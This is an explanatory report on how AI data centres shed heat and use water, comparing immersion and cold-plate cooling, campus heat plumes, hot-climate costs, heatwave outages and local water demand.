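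The methods also have similar PUEs. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, claims 1.04 for two-phase immersion. Intel (2023) gives 1.09 for a single-phase system at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba. Zhang and colleagues calculate 1.07 to 1.08 for cold plates. With 100 MW of IT power, a facility using cold plates would therefore draw 3 to 4 MW more than one matching Sugon's claim.

Some vendors claim much larger savings. Shell says its immersion fluid can cut energy use by up to 48% compared with air cooling. At a site with a PUE of 1.44, the average for large sites, where server fans use 20% of the IT power, eliminating the fans, the cooling and all other overhead would save 44%, so Shell's figure can apply only to an unusually wasteful site.

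### Why AI racks use cold plates

In *Operators warming up to dielectric cold plates*, written for the Uptime Institute, Davis (2025) lists the main advantages of cold plates. The servers fit in standard racks, which an operator can buy from any supplier, and they can share a rack with air-cooled machines, so a company can convert its data centre gradually. Immersion requires redesigning the server's board, power supply and structure, which is why 陶 expects widespread use to be about three years away. Nvidia delivers its racks with cold plates already fitted, so a customer who preferred immersion would have to take apart a machine worth millions of dollars.

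Leaks are a serious weakness of cold plates. Each server needs at least two tube connections, with two more where the tubes join the rack's main pipes, and any of them can drip water onto live electronics. Davis considers a leak almost inevitable in a large installation. Some operators are therefore interested in cold plates that carry a non-conducting fluid. But among companies that told Uptime they were considering liquid cooling, 40% had water cold plates in mind, more than any other kind, and single-phase immersion ranked below both types of cold plate.

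Two-phase immersion has also lost its best-known coolant supplier, 3M. Nearly all two-phase coolants are PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances), a large family of fluorine compounds, many of which persist in the environment for a very long time. 3M (2022) announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025, and the company says it has done so. The decision ended its Novec and Fluorinert coolants. A company selling substitutes wrote in The Engineer that 3M took its last orders in March 2025.

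*Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) says bans in the European Union and the United States drove the largest operators back to cold plates. This overstates the case for Europe, where the general restriction on PFAS is still a proposal. Five European countries submitted the proposal, which covers all uses of PFAS, in January 2023, according to de la Flor Tejero (2026), in *ECHA’s update on the REACH restriction on PFAS*, a presentation by an official of the European Chemicals Agency. In March 2026 the agency's risk committee backed a full ban as the scientifically appropriate option. It also rejected a blanket exemption for volatile PFAS, the law firm Linklaters reports, and two-phase coolants are volatile by design. A second committee, which weighs the economic effects, was due to finish its opinion by the end of 2026, after which the European Commission will propose the rule,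 according to Warmington (2026), in *ECHA committees support PFAS restriction*.

The rule may also cover newer coolants. Opteon 2P50 has a modest warming effect, about ten times that of the same mass of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and it breaks down in the air within months. But it meets the standard international definition of PFAS, and 96% of it remained after a 28-day test with microbes. An operator who fills a hall with tanks today can't be sure they'll be able to buy more fluid in ten years.

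PFAS regulation explains only part of the preference for cold plates, because the largest AI operators did not adopt mineral oil tanks either, and mineral oil contains no PFAS. Oil cools too weakly for the hottest chips, and oil tanks are at least as hard to service as tanks of PFAS fluid.

### Who runs tanks in 2026

The biggest known user of immersion cooling is Sugon, in China. In July 2026 it opened the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards (circuit boards that each carry an AI processor). 杨 (2026) visited for the China Securities Journal and described in *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* how the chips sat in clear liquid with bubbles streaming off them. Sugon plans a second system of the same size. Its senior vice-president, Li Bin, admitted that no large model could yet use all 100,000 cards at once. Training runs had so far used about a tenth of them.

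Sugon's standard unit, the scaleX640, puts 640 cards in one rack, and 16 racks make a cluster of 10,240 cards (李, 2025, *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*). Sugon packs the cards this densely for the same reason Nvidia does, which is that cards in the same unit can exchange data directly. An executive at Lenovo, which makes competing machines, told China Daily that such units are over 30% more efficient than traditional servers (*Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power*, 2026).

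Elsewhere the projects are mostly small. In April 2026 the Singaporean company Keppel was about to start a six-month trial of Shell's single-phase fluid in one working data centre. Castrol, which sells coolants, found that nine in ten of the industry leaders it surveyed were considering making immersion their main system by 2030, though many of them may not end up doing so.

A survey by 451 Research (2026), in a report distributed by the chip company AMD, found that 49% of operators with AI workloads used two-phase immersion, more than any other method. This is hard to believe so soon after 3M's exit and when cold plates hold most of the market. Perhaps operators with a single test tank gave the same answer as those with a full hall.

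### Does a dense rack need a tank?

Racks can draw more than 250 kW without immersion cooling. Abele and colleagues repeat a common view that air works up to about 50 kW per rack and that above this operators are turning to immersion, which can handle 250 kW. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack has almost reached 250 kW with cold plates. In July 2026 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, showed the AI Rack 3.0, which draws 500 kW per rack and 1 MW per pair, according to 快科技's *彻底告别风冷！字节跳动兆瓦级算力系统曝光 采用100%液冷+800V架构* (2026). Its coolant is piped to each server, with no immersion tank.

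Only Sugon's rack goes higher. *Inside scaleX640*, by Architects' Tech Alliance, lists 1.72 MW of cooling for a pair of racks, or 860 kW each, and 陶 reports that Sugon now sells 900 kW racks.

| Rack | Cooling | Power per rack | AI chips or cards | Power for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Cold plates | 190–230 kW | 72 | 2.6–3.2 kW |
| ByteDance AI Rack 3.0 | Liquid piped to servers | 500 kW | up to 288 | 1.7 kW |
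| Sugon scaleX640 | Two-phase immersion | up to 860 kW | 640 | up to 1.3 kW |

The last column divides the rack's power by the number of chips or cards, so it includes a share for memory, networking and other parts. Sugon's rack uses the most power because it holds the most cards. Each card uses less than half the power of a Rubin GPU at its top setting, so it is easier to cool. The 900 kW figure mainly reflects how many cards Sugon fits in a cabinet, though 陶 takes it as a sign that Sugon is about two years ahead of Nvidia in cooling.

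Cold plates could probably cool a 900 kW rack too. With Nvidia's coolant and a 10 °C rise in coolant temperature, the rack would need about 1,340 litres a minute, through a pipe some 11 centimetres wide. The plumbing would be awkward but physically possible. Immersion may be the easier way to build racks near a megawatt, but the machines already on show prove that an operator can reach 500 kW without it.

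### A smaller hall, the same heat

Immersion tanks save indoor space. If the Zhengzhou cluster consists of scaleX640 racks, it needs about 156, which at three square metres each would cover slightly more floor than a basketball court, plus room for the condensing equipment. An operator with a small building and a large power connection could therefore fit in far more computing than air cooling allows.

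Tanks save almost no outdoor cooling equipment, because those 156 racks could still give off up to 134 MW of heat. Masanet's diagrams show an immersion tank in place of a rack, connected to the same heat exchanger, water loop and chiller in the yard. Someone estimating a site's computing from its outdoor equipment would get much the same answer for tanks as for cold plates.

In a hot place, immersion tanks may even need more cooling equipment than cold plates. Gigabyte's single-phase tank takes cooling water at 20 to 35 °C. By Masanet's rule of thumb, a dry cooler can supply 35 °C water only while the outside air is at 30 °C or below, but it can supply the warmer coolant in Nvidia's racks in air of up to 40 °C. The air temperature limit for a two-phase tank filled with Opteon 2P50 is somewhere between the two, since its condenser has to stay well below 49 °C for the vapour to turn back into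 liquid.

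## Gigawatt campuses in hot places

Heat is most likely to limit a site's size at the largest campuses in the hottest places. One such campus is Stargate Abilene, which Crusoe built in dry west Texas, where July afternoons average about 35 °C. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The campus has eight matching buildings, each with about 103 MW of IT power. The last two probably started operating around the beginning of November 2026, bringing the total to 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026).

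Two operating AI sites are larger. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest in September 2026, at about 946 MW. By November, Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it, at about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

### How Abilene sheds its heat

Each Abilene building has its own closed loop of water, which carries heat from the data halls to air-cooled chillers outside. Epoch AI describes the chillers as rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each. The fans blow outside air across pipes of hot refrigerant, so no water evaporates. According to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025), operators seldom use this system on such a scale because it costs more to own and maintain. Crusoe chose it anyway to save water. According to Grizzel's *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI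 data centers* (2026), Oracle also plans non-evaporative loops in Michigan and Wisconsin. Those states are cooler, so the Texas heat isn't the reason for the design.

Each building has its own cooling, so the campus could grow from one building to eight without needing bigger pipes or pumps. Crusoe could presumably have added a ninth the same way. In January 2026, the third building had all its chillers and the fourth had about 80%, while the others had few or none.

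The chillers use a lot of electricity on a hot day. Epoch AI estimates that each building can draw 147 MW in total, 1.43 times its IT power. All eight would then draw about 1.2 GW and give off as much heat. Another Stargate campus, in neighbouring Shackelford County, is to have 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts its total at about 2 GW, because Texas summers are hot and closed loops are less efficient than evaporation. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the same 2 GW would run nearly 1.7 GW of IT equipment. The extra IT power would be more than that of two Abilene buildings.

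### Power stations already shed more

Many industrial sites give off a gigawatt of heat. Steam power stations turn about a third to two-fifths of their heat into electricity and shed most of the rest through cooling equipment. Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in the desert west of Phoenix, Arizona, has supplied about 4 GW of electricity and shed about 8 GW of heat since the 1980s. That is nearly seven times as much heat as Abilene sheds.

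Palo Verde cools itself by evaporating water, but a site can also shed several gigawatts of heat using air alone. Medupi, a coal-fired station in South Africa with 4.8 GW of capacity, condenses its steam in fan-cooled radiators that carry away roughly 6 GW of heat. The steam condenses at between 50 and 60 °C, and coolant leaves Nvidia's newest racks at about 55 °C. Engineers therefore already know how to release five times Abilene's heat into warm air at about these temperatures without evaporating water.

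### Hot exhaust in the intakes

The nearest limit on a site is the air within a few metres of its own fans. A chiller or dry cooler sucks in air at the sides and blows it out hotter at the top. If some of that exhaust finds its way back to an intake, the machine has to work with hotter air than the weather forecast would suggest. Suppose a fraction r of the intake air is exhaust, and each pass through the machine warms the air by ΔT. The intake is then hotter than the surrounding air by

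r × ΔT ÷ (1 − r)

If air warms by 10 °C as it passes through the cooling equipment, an intake drawing in 20% exhaust is 2.5 °C hotter than the surrounding air, and one drawing in 50% exhaust is 10 °C hotter. A dry cooler's coolant warms by the same amount as the intake air. A chiller uses more electricity as the intake air gets hotter, and at some intake temperature, often around 50 °C, it has to reduce its output or shut down.

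Bad layouts can cause a lot of recirculation. In an example from SimuTech Group's *Smarter Data Center Cooling*, chillers took in air at 133 °F (56 °C), 23 °F (13 °C) hotter than the air outside the yard. A simple canopy with holes in it, placed at the height of the exhaust ducts, almost eliminated the problem and cut the fans' airflow by 7%. These results come from a simulation by a company that sells such simulations, so the case may be extreme.

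Spacing chillers away from walls also helps. *Where to place air-cooled chillers*, in ES Magazine, reports a simulation of a bank of chillers beside a three-storey building. Stronger winds drove more exhaust back into the intakes. Moving the chillers away from the wall let in fresh air from both sides, but distances beyond about 10 feet (3 metres) made little further difference. A rural campus can easily spare 3 metres. City sites have more trouble because operators there are trying to fit more and more chillers onto the same roof, as Sachchithanantham notes in *Why external CFDs matter in data centre design*.

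On a campus, one building's exhaust can also drift into the next building's intakes. The wind engineering firm RWDI notes that air moves very differently around a group of buildings than around one in open country. The warming at the downwind edge is roughly

ΔT = q × L ÷ (1,200 × u × h)

Here q is the heat released per square metre of land, L is the length of the campus along the wind, u is the wind speed, and h is the depth of air that the heat mixes into. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1,200 joules.

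The Shackelford County campus would release 2 GW of heat over 4.9 square kilometres, or about 410 watts per square metre. If the site were square, it would be 2.2 kilometres across. On a night with an 11-kilometre-an-hour wind, air crossing the site would warm by 2.5 °C if the heat stayed in the lowest 100 metres. On a sunny afternoon, when the ground heats the air and mixes it to a depth of a kilometre or more, the warming would be about a quarter of a degree. The effect is therefore largest at night, when the air is cool and the chillers have spare capacity.

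Warming increases with the length of the campus, so a campus with ten times the area and the same layout would warm the night air by about 8 °C. That is probably an overestimate, because a larger body of hot air rises further and mixes with more of the air above. The designer could also leave wider gaps between buildings. Heat therefore makes a very large campus more spread out and somewhat less efficient, but cooling does not suddenly become impossible at any size.

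Dry cooling needs land, but little compared with what these developers buy. Construction Dive reports that David Sailor, a geographer at Arizona State University, said a good-sized data centre gives off 2,000 to 6,000 watts of heat per square metre. At that rate, a data centre giving off 2 GW of heat would cover between a third of a square kilometre and one square kilometre, or 7% to 20% of the Shackelford site.

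### Measuring the plume in Phoenix

Sailor led the first study to measure air temperatures directly upwind and downwind of data centres. Sailor, Soroush Samareh Abolhassani and Eli Martin fitted cars with fast, accurate temperature sensors and sent them around four sites in the Phoenix area between 18 June and 25 October 2025. The sites ranged from a single 36 MW building in Mesa to a 169 MW campus in Chandler. The team used several cars at once to compare the upwind and downwind sides of a site at the same moment, and portable weather stations recorded the wind.

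Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* reports that the air leaving the cooling equipment was 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) hotter than the surrounding air. Downwind air averaged 1.3 to 1.6 °F (0.7 to 0.9 °C) warmer than upwind air, and was at most 4 °F (2.2 °C) warmer. The difference was detectable up to a third of a mile (about 500 metres) from the edge of a site.

Exhaust that starts 11 °C hotter than its surroundings and ends up 0.8 °C hotter has mixed with about 13 times its own volume of cooler air. Typical exhaust from a site of this size would therefore have only a small effect on another data centre a few streets away. The same warming is more serious for residents, because Phoenix is already dangerously hot in summer and an extra degree makes people run their air conditioners harder, which adds more heat to the streets.

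Four sites in one desert city are not enough for a general rule. Sailor said before publication that the warming depends heavily on wind and time of day, since daytime turbulence mixes the heat upwards. Comparing upwind with downwind air also can't fully separate warming caused by the exhaust from warming caused by a site's dark roofs and car parks. The largest of the four sites gives off about a seventh as much heat as Abilene, so nobody has yet measured the plume from a gigawatt campus.

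Sailor suggests using stronger vertical fans to push the hot air higher and removing the decorative walls that hide rooftop equipment. Construction Dive adds that liquid cooling releases less heat, but only by the amount of energy it saves on server fans and chillers.

### Sixteen gigawatts in one valley

The Stratos project in Utah would release far more heat than any data centre now running. The investor Kevin O'Leary proposed it for Hansel Valley, north of the Great Salt Lake, with 9 GW of power from gas plants on the site. Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, told Grist that it would give off about 16 GW of heat. The computers would produce 9 GW of that, and the gas plants, which are about 57% efficient, would produce about 7 GW.

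Davies estimated that this would warm the valley by 5 °F (3 °C) during the day and by up to 28 °F (16 °C) at night. Fox 13's *USU professor warns Box Elder Co. data center could release* describes the same analysis but gives the night-time figure as 12 °F (7 °C).

The formula above helps explain why such estimates vary. If the 16 GW were spread evenly over the project's 40,000 acres (162 square kilometres), a steady 11-kilometre-an-hour wind and a mixing depth of 100 metres would give 3.5 °C of warming. In nearly still air, with the heat trapped in the lowest 50 metres, the warming would be 21 °C. Davies's higher estimate is possible on the calmest nights, but probably not on most. The daytime estimate looks high unless the hills keep the air from mixing. Wei Zhang, a climate scientist at the same university, said the heat could alter local winds but its exact effect needs more study, according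 to KSL's *Proposed mega data center draws concerns over 'heat island effect'*.

The developer's plans have since changed. KSL's *Stratos Project water application reveals new details on massive data center* reports that the developer's October 2026 application for water rights lists 11 clusters of data centres and 7.5 GW of gas generation. Dezeen's *First images of Gensler-designed 60-building data centre development in Utah revealed* says the first phase would put 60 data centres on 10,000 acres. If all 7.5 GW were on that land, the heat per square metre would be more than three times as high as in Davies's version, although the total heat would be lower.

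### What a hot climate costs

Chillers run for more hours in a hot place, and they use more electricity in each of those hours. For an amount of heat Q, a chiller needs roughly

W = Q × (T_hot − T_cold) ÷ (0.5 × T_cold)

The two temperatures are the refrigerant's temperatures where it releases heat and where it absorbs heat, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The 0.5 is there because real chillers reach about half the maximum efficiency that is physically possible.

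The United Arab Emirates is one of the hardest places to cool a large campus. In May 2025 the Emirati and US governments announced a site in Abu Dhabi planned to reach 5 GW, including 1 GW for the Stargate UAE project. Suppose part of the site gives off 100 MW of heat on a 46 °C afternoon. The chillers' refrigerant must be at about 58 °C to shed heat into that air. If the servers need water at 20 °C, the refrigerant must absorb heat at about 15 °C, and the chillers will use about 30 MW.

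The chillers do much less work if the coolant enters the racks at 45 °C. It leaves at about 55 °C, and by Masanet's rule of thumb a dry cooler can bring it down to 51 °C, which is 5 °C above the air temperature. This removes 40% of the heat. The chillers remove the other 60%, moving it across a temperature difference of 18 °C instead of 43 °C, and use about 7 MW for every 100 MW of computers. Ignoring fans, pumps and other overheads, each gigawatt of electricity supply could run about 935 MW of computers with the warm coolant, compared with 770 MW with the cold water.

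Abu Dhabi still needs those chillers. Dry coolers alone would be enough there only with coolant at 50 °C, the highest figure for any city that Zhang and colleagues simulated. Nvidia's limit is 45 °C. Ali Heydari, who directs data centre cooling at Nvidia, says that some climates might need chillers for about 1% of the year, or 88 hours. Even if a site would need chillers that rarely, its operator has to either buy them and reserve power for them or slow the computers down on the hottest afternoons.

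Data centres that can use warm coolant are easier to cool in the tropics than in the desert. Singapore's afternoons rarely pass 35 °C, and its record is 37 °C, so a dry cooler there could supply 45 °C coolant in every hour of the year. But a data centre there that needs water at 20 °C has to run its chillers all year, because the air seldom falls below 23 °C, even at night, and is so humid that evaporation helps little.

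Singapore's rules date from the era of air-cooled servers. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used too much of the island's electricity, and resumed in 2022 with a pilot scheme that required a PUE of 1.3 or better. In 2023 it published a standard for tropical data centres, which guides operators towards running their halls at 26 °C or above. The government estimates that each extra degree saves 2% to 5% of the cooling energy. In its 2024 plan, it aims to bring every data centre down to a PUE of 1.3 within ten years.

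In 2013 Facebook reported a PUE of about 1.07 for its data centre in Luleå, in northern Sweden, which blows outside air through the servers. At that PUE, an operator with 100 MW of supply could run about 93 MW of IT equipment, compared with 77 MW at Singapore's target. The real gap is slightly smaller, because PUE counts the fans inside Luleå's servers as IT equipment.

Liquid cooling further narrows the gap between hot and cool climates. Zhang and colleagues calculated PUEs of 1.07 to 1.19 for systems with dry coolers, across all climates and coolant temperatures from 20 to 50 °C. A site with a 100 MW supply would have about 9 MW more for computing at the lowest PUE than at the highest. Raising the coolant from 20 to 35 °C cut cooling energy by 21% to 59%, with the largest savings generally in hot places. When they included the extra power that hotter chips draw, the best coolant temperature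 with evaporative cooling was 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco, so an operator in a cool city gains little from very warm coolant.

These PUEs are annual averages, so they understate how much power a site needs on the hottest afternoon. That peak demand determines how many chips the operator can install.

### Failures in heatwaves

Some of the best-known heat failures have happened in Britain, where operators size their equipment for mild summers. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in the UK passed 40 °C for the first time, the cooling failed in one of Google's London buildings and brought down several cloud services, according to DCD's *Cooling failure brings down Google Cloud data center in London*. Oracle's London data centre also had cooling trouble.

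Google had the cooling running again by about 10 p.m., but the disruption to its services lasted 18 hours and 23 minutes in total, Computing reported. Google caused part of the disruption itself when it tried to route internal traffic away from the affected zone, one of three in its London region, and mistakenly routed it away from all three. Customers then lost access to storage that should have survived the loss of one zone.

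Dawn, an AI supercomputer at the University of Cambridge, had a longer outage in 2026. It went offline on 27 June, the day after the UK confirmed a June record of 37.7 °C, and users did not get full access back until 6 July. Its cooling equipment reportedly failed in the heat, according to *Too hot to compute* (2026), a blog post by the weather data company OpenWeather.

Operators in Phoenix expect 37.7 °C on most summer days and buy equipment to match, so an unusually hot day is more dangerous than a hot climate. Operators in cool countries can protect themselves by buying larger coolers, but the extra capacity sits idle most of the time, so they are tempted to leave it out.

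### Why developers build where they do

Three of the five largest AI campuses that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are in hot states (New Mexico, Louisiana and Tennessee). The other two are in Wisconsin and Indiana, which have cold winters and mild summers by American standards. North America accounted for 80% of the power in the giant data centre proposals of 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). If cooling decided where AI campuses went, most would be in places like Iceland, whose chamber of commerce has advertised "virtually free cooling all year round", according to a 2022 article on Columbia University's website.

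Access to electricity explains more of the pattern. A developer may wait years for a large grid connection, and at least three of the seven Stargate sites avoid the wait by burning gas on site. All three are in Texas or New Mexico. Utah officials said O'Leary chose Hansel Valley because a gas pipeline runs through it. The extra power for chillers matters much less to a developer than years of delay. Even at Shackelford, where cooling and other overheads take about 600 MW at the peak, the developer can make up for the heat by building a larger gas plant.

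Cheap land in these places leaves room for dry coolers, but residents can still stop a project. *Waste-to-Energy-Coupled AI Data Centers* (2025) lists local caps on heat and water among the practical limits on AI sites, along with grid connections and long waits for equipment. Planning authorities often ask for airflow simulations of a site's heat, according to Judge's *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (2026), and some campaign groups now want developers to compensate for local warming. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres. In Utah, the Stratos developer halved its plans after protests, mainly about water, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026).

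National policy can outweigh both the climate and the local grid. Abu Dhabi has some of the worst summer weather of any data centre hub, but it has cheap energy, state money and a government that wants the industry. The campus there could go ahead only with American permission to import Nvidia's chips. While Singapore restricted new projects, developers built heavily in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, where the weather is the same.

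## Water for cooling

Many protests against data centres are about water, and it was the main issue in those against Stratos in Utah. How much water a data centre uses depends more on the cooling equipment outside it than on its number of chips. Google's data centres in The Dalles, an Oregon town of about 16,200 people, evaporate water in cooling towers. Microsoft's new campus at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, cools most of its servers with a sealed loop of water that doesn't evaporate.

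### How much water evaporation takes

Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules. A site that sheds all its servers' heat this way loses

3.6 ÷ 2.4 = 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour.

For 100 MW of servers running all day, that comes to 3.6 million litres, or about one and a half Olympic swimming pools.

This is the upper bound for the servers' heat alone. Heat from chillers and the water that operators drain from the towers can raise the total. Microsoft's data centres of the early 2000s used 2.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, according to *Inside Microsoft's two-decade push to cut water intensity while scaling for growth* (Priest and Solomon, 2026).

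Most operators now use much less. Han and colleagues collected 2024 figures for the US data centres of five of the largest operators, whose WUEs ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 and averaged 0.55. Microsoft's average in 2025 was 0.27. Google's was about 1.0, judging by the totals in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*. Google consumed 41 billion litres of water in 2025 and used 44 terawatt-hours of energy, of which about 40 would have reached the IT equipment at a PUE of 1.09.

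The gap between these figures and 1.5 is mostly due to weather. Many of Microsoft's halls blow outside air through the servers and add water only when the air is hotter than 29.4 °C. Priest and Solomon say this happens less than 5% of the time in Dublin and Amsterdam, about 10% in Virginia and up to 40% in Phoenix. Ten per cent of 1.5 is 0.15, close to the WUE of 0.14 that Han and colleagues give for one operator's sites in northern Virginia. Cooling towers evaporate water all year, but they also lose some heat by warming the air, especially in winter.

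A company's average is a poor guide to any one site. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists water and electricity for each place where the company owns data centres. In the year to June 2025, the Phoenix sites took in about 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour of electricity, those in Boydton, Virginia, about 0.12, and those in Dublin about 0.01.

### The Dalles and Mount Pleasant

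Google used nearly 550 million gallons (2.1 billion litres) of water in The Dalles in 2025, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google’s data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). That was 26% more than in 2024 and nearly 40% of all the water the city used. Google says it cools with water there to save energy, and reports a cooling overhead of 6% at its second campus in the town.

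A site's water use also gives a rough idea of its size. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they take in. On that basis, Google evaporated about 1.6 billion litres in The Dalles in 2025, enough to remove the heat from 120 MW of equipment running all year. Outsiders can make the same estimate for any site with cooling towers if they can get its water records, which may involve a court case. In 2021 The Dalles sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use private, according to Sierra Club's *Data Centers Are Hogging This Town's Water*. The city of Racine, which supplies Mount Pleasant, released Microsoft's projections only after an environmental group sued, Wisconsin Public Radio reported.

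*Sustainable by design* (2024) describes Microsoft's sealed design, which, like the one at Abilene, connects a closed loop of water to air-cooled chillers. Microsoft expected each data centre to save more than 125 million litres a year compared with one at the company's average WUE at the time, 0.30. The saving would be about five times as large compared with a site that removes all its heat by evaporating water.

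The campus still needs some water. The sealed loop cools over 90% of the campus, and the rest uses outside air, with evaporation on the hottest days. Microsoft expects the campus at full size to use 8.44 million gallons (32 million litres) a year and return about 6 million gallons of that to the municipal system, according to The Daily Reporter (2026). Microsoft plans to replace the water in the loop about every six years.

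| | The Dalles, 2025 | Mount Pleasant, planned |
|---|---|---|
| Main cooling method | Cooling towers | Sealed loop and air-cooled chillers |
| Average day | 5.7 million litres | 0.09 million litres |
| Hottest day | about 12.6 million litres | 2.7 million litres |

The hottest-day figure for The Dalles is an estimate. It assumes that Google's use peaks at 2.21 times the average, the ratio Han and colleagues report for the part of the town's network that serves the site. The figure for Mount Pleasant comes from Racine's projections, as reported by the Vernon Reporter. Wisconsin's water regulator gave a lower figure, 1.8 million litres.

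The Dalles uses about 65 times as much water on an average day as Microsoft plans to use at Mount Pleasant, but less than five times as much on the hottest day. Nearly all of Mount Pleasant's planned peak use comes from the small part of the campus that evaporates water.

Operators sometimes call a site "closed-loop" when only the indoor pipes are sealed. Han and colleagues describe an Indiana data centre whose owner advertises a closed loop that recirculates the same water. The owner has still reserved 8 million gallons (30 million litres) a day, because the outdoor equipment will evaporate water in hot weather.

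### What a town has to supply

In 2025 Google withdrew 55.6 billion litres of water, returned 14.5 billion and consumed the other 41.1 billion, mostly by evaporation. Homes consume 5% to 15% of the water they withdraw, because most of it goes down the drain to a treatment works and back to a river. A data centre therefore leaves much less water for people downstream than homes that withdraw the same amount.

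A town can supply a site only if its treatment plant, pumps and pipes can cope with the busiest day of the year, so annual totals of either kind are not enough to judge by. That day usually comes in a heatwave, when everyone else wants more water too. The peaking factor is the highest day's use divided by the average day's. Han and colleagues give typical peaking factors of 1.5 to 2.5 for other users and about 2.2 for cooling towers. For a large data centre in Iowa that evaporates water only in hot weather, they estimate at least 6.45. Mount Pleasant's peaking factor is about 30.

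A site can therefore have an excellent WUE and still strain a water system. Priest and Solomon say that cooling with outside air takes up to 90% less water than traditional systems, but an operator who switches may still need a water pipe almost as large. Storage tanks can help for a few hours but not through a month of hot weather.

According to Han and colleagues, a 100 MW site with evaporative cooling generally has to reserve 1.9 to 9.5 million litres of water a day. The high end is well above the 3.6 million litres calculated for evaporation, probably because it also allows for drained water, heat from chillers and a safety margin. In the latest national survey, from 2006, the average American water system had 2.7 million litres a day to spare at peak demand. Systems serving 100,000 to 500,000 people averaged 14.6 million litres spare, which is less than the low estimate for a gigawatt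 campus.

### Water or electricity

Quartz (2026) reported that Google estimates cooling with water instead of air cuts a data centre's energy use by roughly 10%. Han and colleagues compared two sites that one company runs in Nevada and found that the site that mostly used dry cooling had an annual PUE 6% to 10% higher.

The gap is wider on hot afternoons. Stargate Abilene, which evaporates no water, can draw 1.43 times its IT power. If a site with cooling towers peaked at 1.1 times, it would need 23% less power at its peak for the same computing. With a 1 GW supply, it could run about 910 MW of computers, compared with 700 MW at Abilene's ratio. Microsoft expects its sealed design to raise energy use only slightly over a whole year, because the chips can tolerate warm coolant.

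Some of the water saved on site may evaporate at a power station instead. A modern gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 0.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour it generates, and a nuclear plant about 2.5. Wind and solar farms use almost none. At Abilene's peak, dry cooling needs about 0.33 kilowatt-hours more per kilowatt-hour of computing than the site with towers. Generating that extra electricity would evaporate 0.3 litres at the gas plant or 0.8 at the nuclear plant, compared with about 1.5 litres from the site's towers. Dry cooling therefore usually saves water overall, even in the hours when it is least efficient.

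With either design, power stations still use water to generate the servers' electricity. In its 2024 report, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 800 billion more. Little of the power stations' water is drinking water, so it rarely takes up a town's treatment capacity.

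### The dispute over national totals

The newest national estimates come from Han and colleagues, who used companies' disclosures instead of simulations. Their figures imply that American data centres withdrew 94 to 109 billion litres in 2024. If water use per unit of computing stays the same, they expect 300 to 570 billion litres in 2030. If it falls by 10% a year, the 2030 total would be about half that.

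Companies' total water consumption is also rising. Google's grew by 34% in 2025 and is now more than double its 2021 level (Axios, *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring*, 2026). Microsoft's grew by 22% in the year to June 2025, to 8.2 billion litres, and half the water it withdrew came from areas short of water. Amazon's data centres consumed over 2.5 billion gallons (9.5 billion litres) in a year (Trock, *Do All Data Centers Require Water?*, 2026). Google consumed five times as much water as Microsoft but only about 18% more energy, so the difference in water use comes mainly from how they cool their servers.

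Google argues that the national total is small, because American data centres use less than 1% as much water as Americans put on their lawns. Government Technology traced the comparison to the Lawrence Berkeley report and a federal estimate that households use nearly 8 billion gallons (30 billion litres) a day outdoors. The claim is true of water used on site, but the figure rises to about 8% when it includes water used by the power stations that supply the data centres. The growth that Han and colleagues expect would raise the on-site figure alone to 3–5% by 2030.

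Han and colleagues calculate that data centres will need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new water-system capacity between 2024 and 2030 if water use per unit of computing doesn't improve. New York City uses about 3.8 billion litres a day. Building that capacity would cost $7 billion to $58 billion. The capacity figure adds up the peak reserved for every site, including spare capacity, although the sites won't all peak on the same day. They estimate that actual withdrawals in 2030 will be only 0.6% to 1.1% of what public systems supply nationally. The share of consumption is higher, at 4% to 7%, because data centres return so little of the water they withdraw.

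Some popular figures are less reliable. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute, an American non-profit, says in *Data Centers and Water Consumption* that a large data centre can consume up to 5 million gallons (19 million litres) a day, or 1.8 billion gallons a year. Consuming that much would require a site to shed about 525 MW of heat by evaporation alone, all year. Such a site is possible but would be exceptional. Google's data centre site at Council Bluffs, Iowa, withdrew 1.4 billion gallons in 2024 and returned some of it.

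Marketplace's *How much water do data centers use?* (2026) repeats the claim that writing a 100-word email with AI takes about a bottle of water to cool the servers. Evaporating a half-litre bottle of water removes as much heat as one Rubin GPU at its top setting gives off in nearly nine minutes. A GPU can write an email in seconds while serving many other users, so the estimate is far too high for current machines.

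Data centres use little water nationally, and Google's comparison with lawns is fair at that scale, but it does not address local peaks in demand. A town may have to supply several million litres to one data centre on the hottest day of the year.

### Projects that ran short of water

In 2025, a data centre developer in Newton County, Georgia, asked for about 6 million gallons (23 million litres) of water a day, more than the existing system could supply. In Indiana, the site that reserved 30 million litres a day may not be able to run at full capacity until 2031, when the state expects to finish new pipelines and treatment works. Han and colleagues' study describes both cases.

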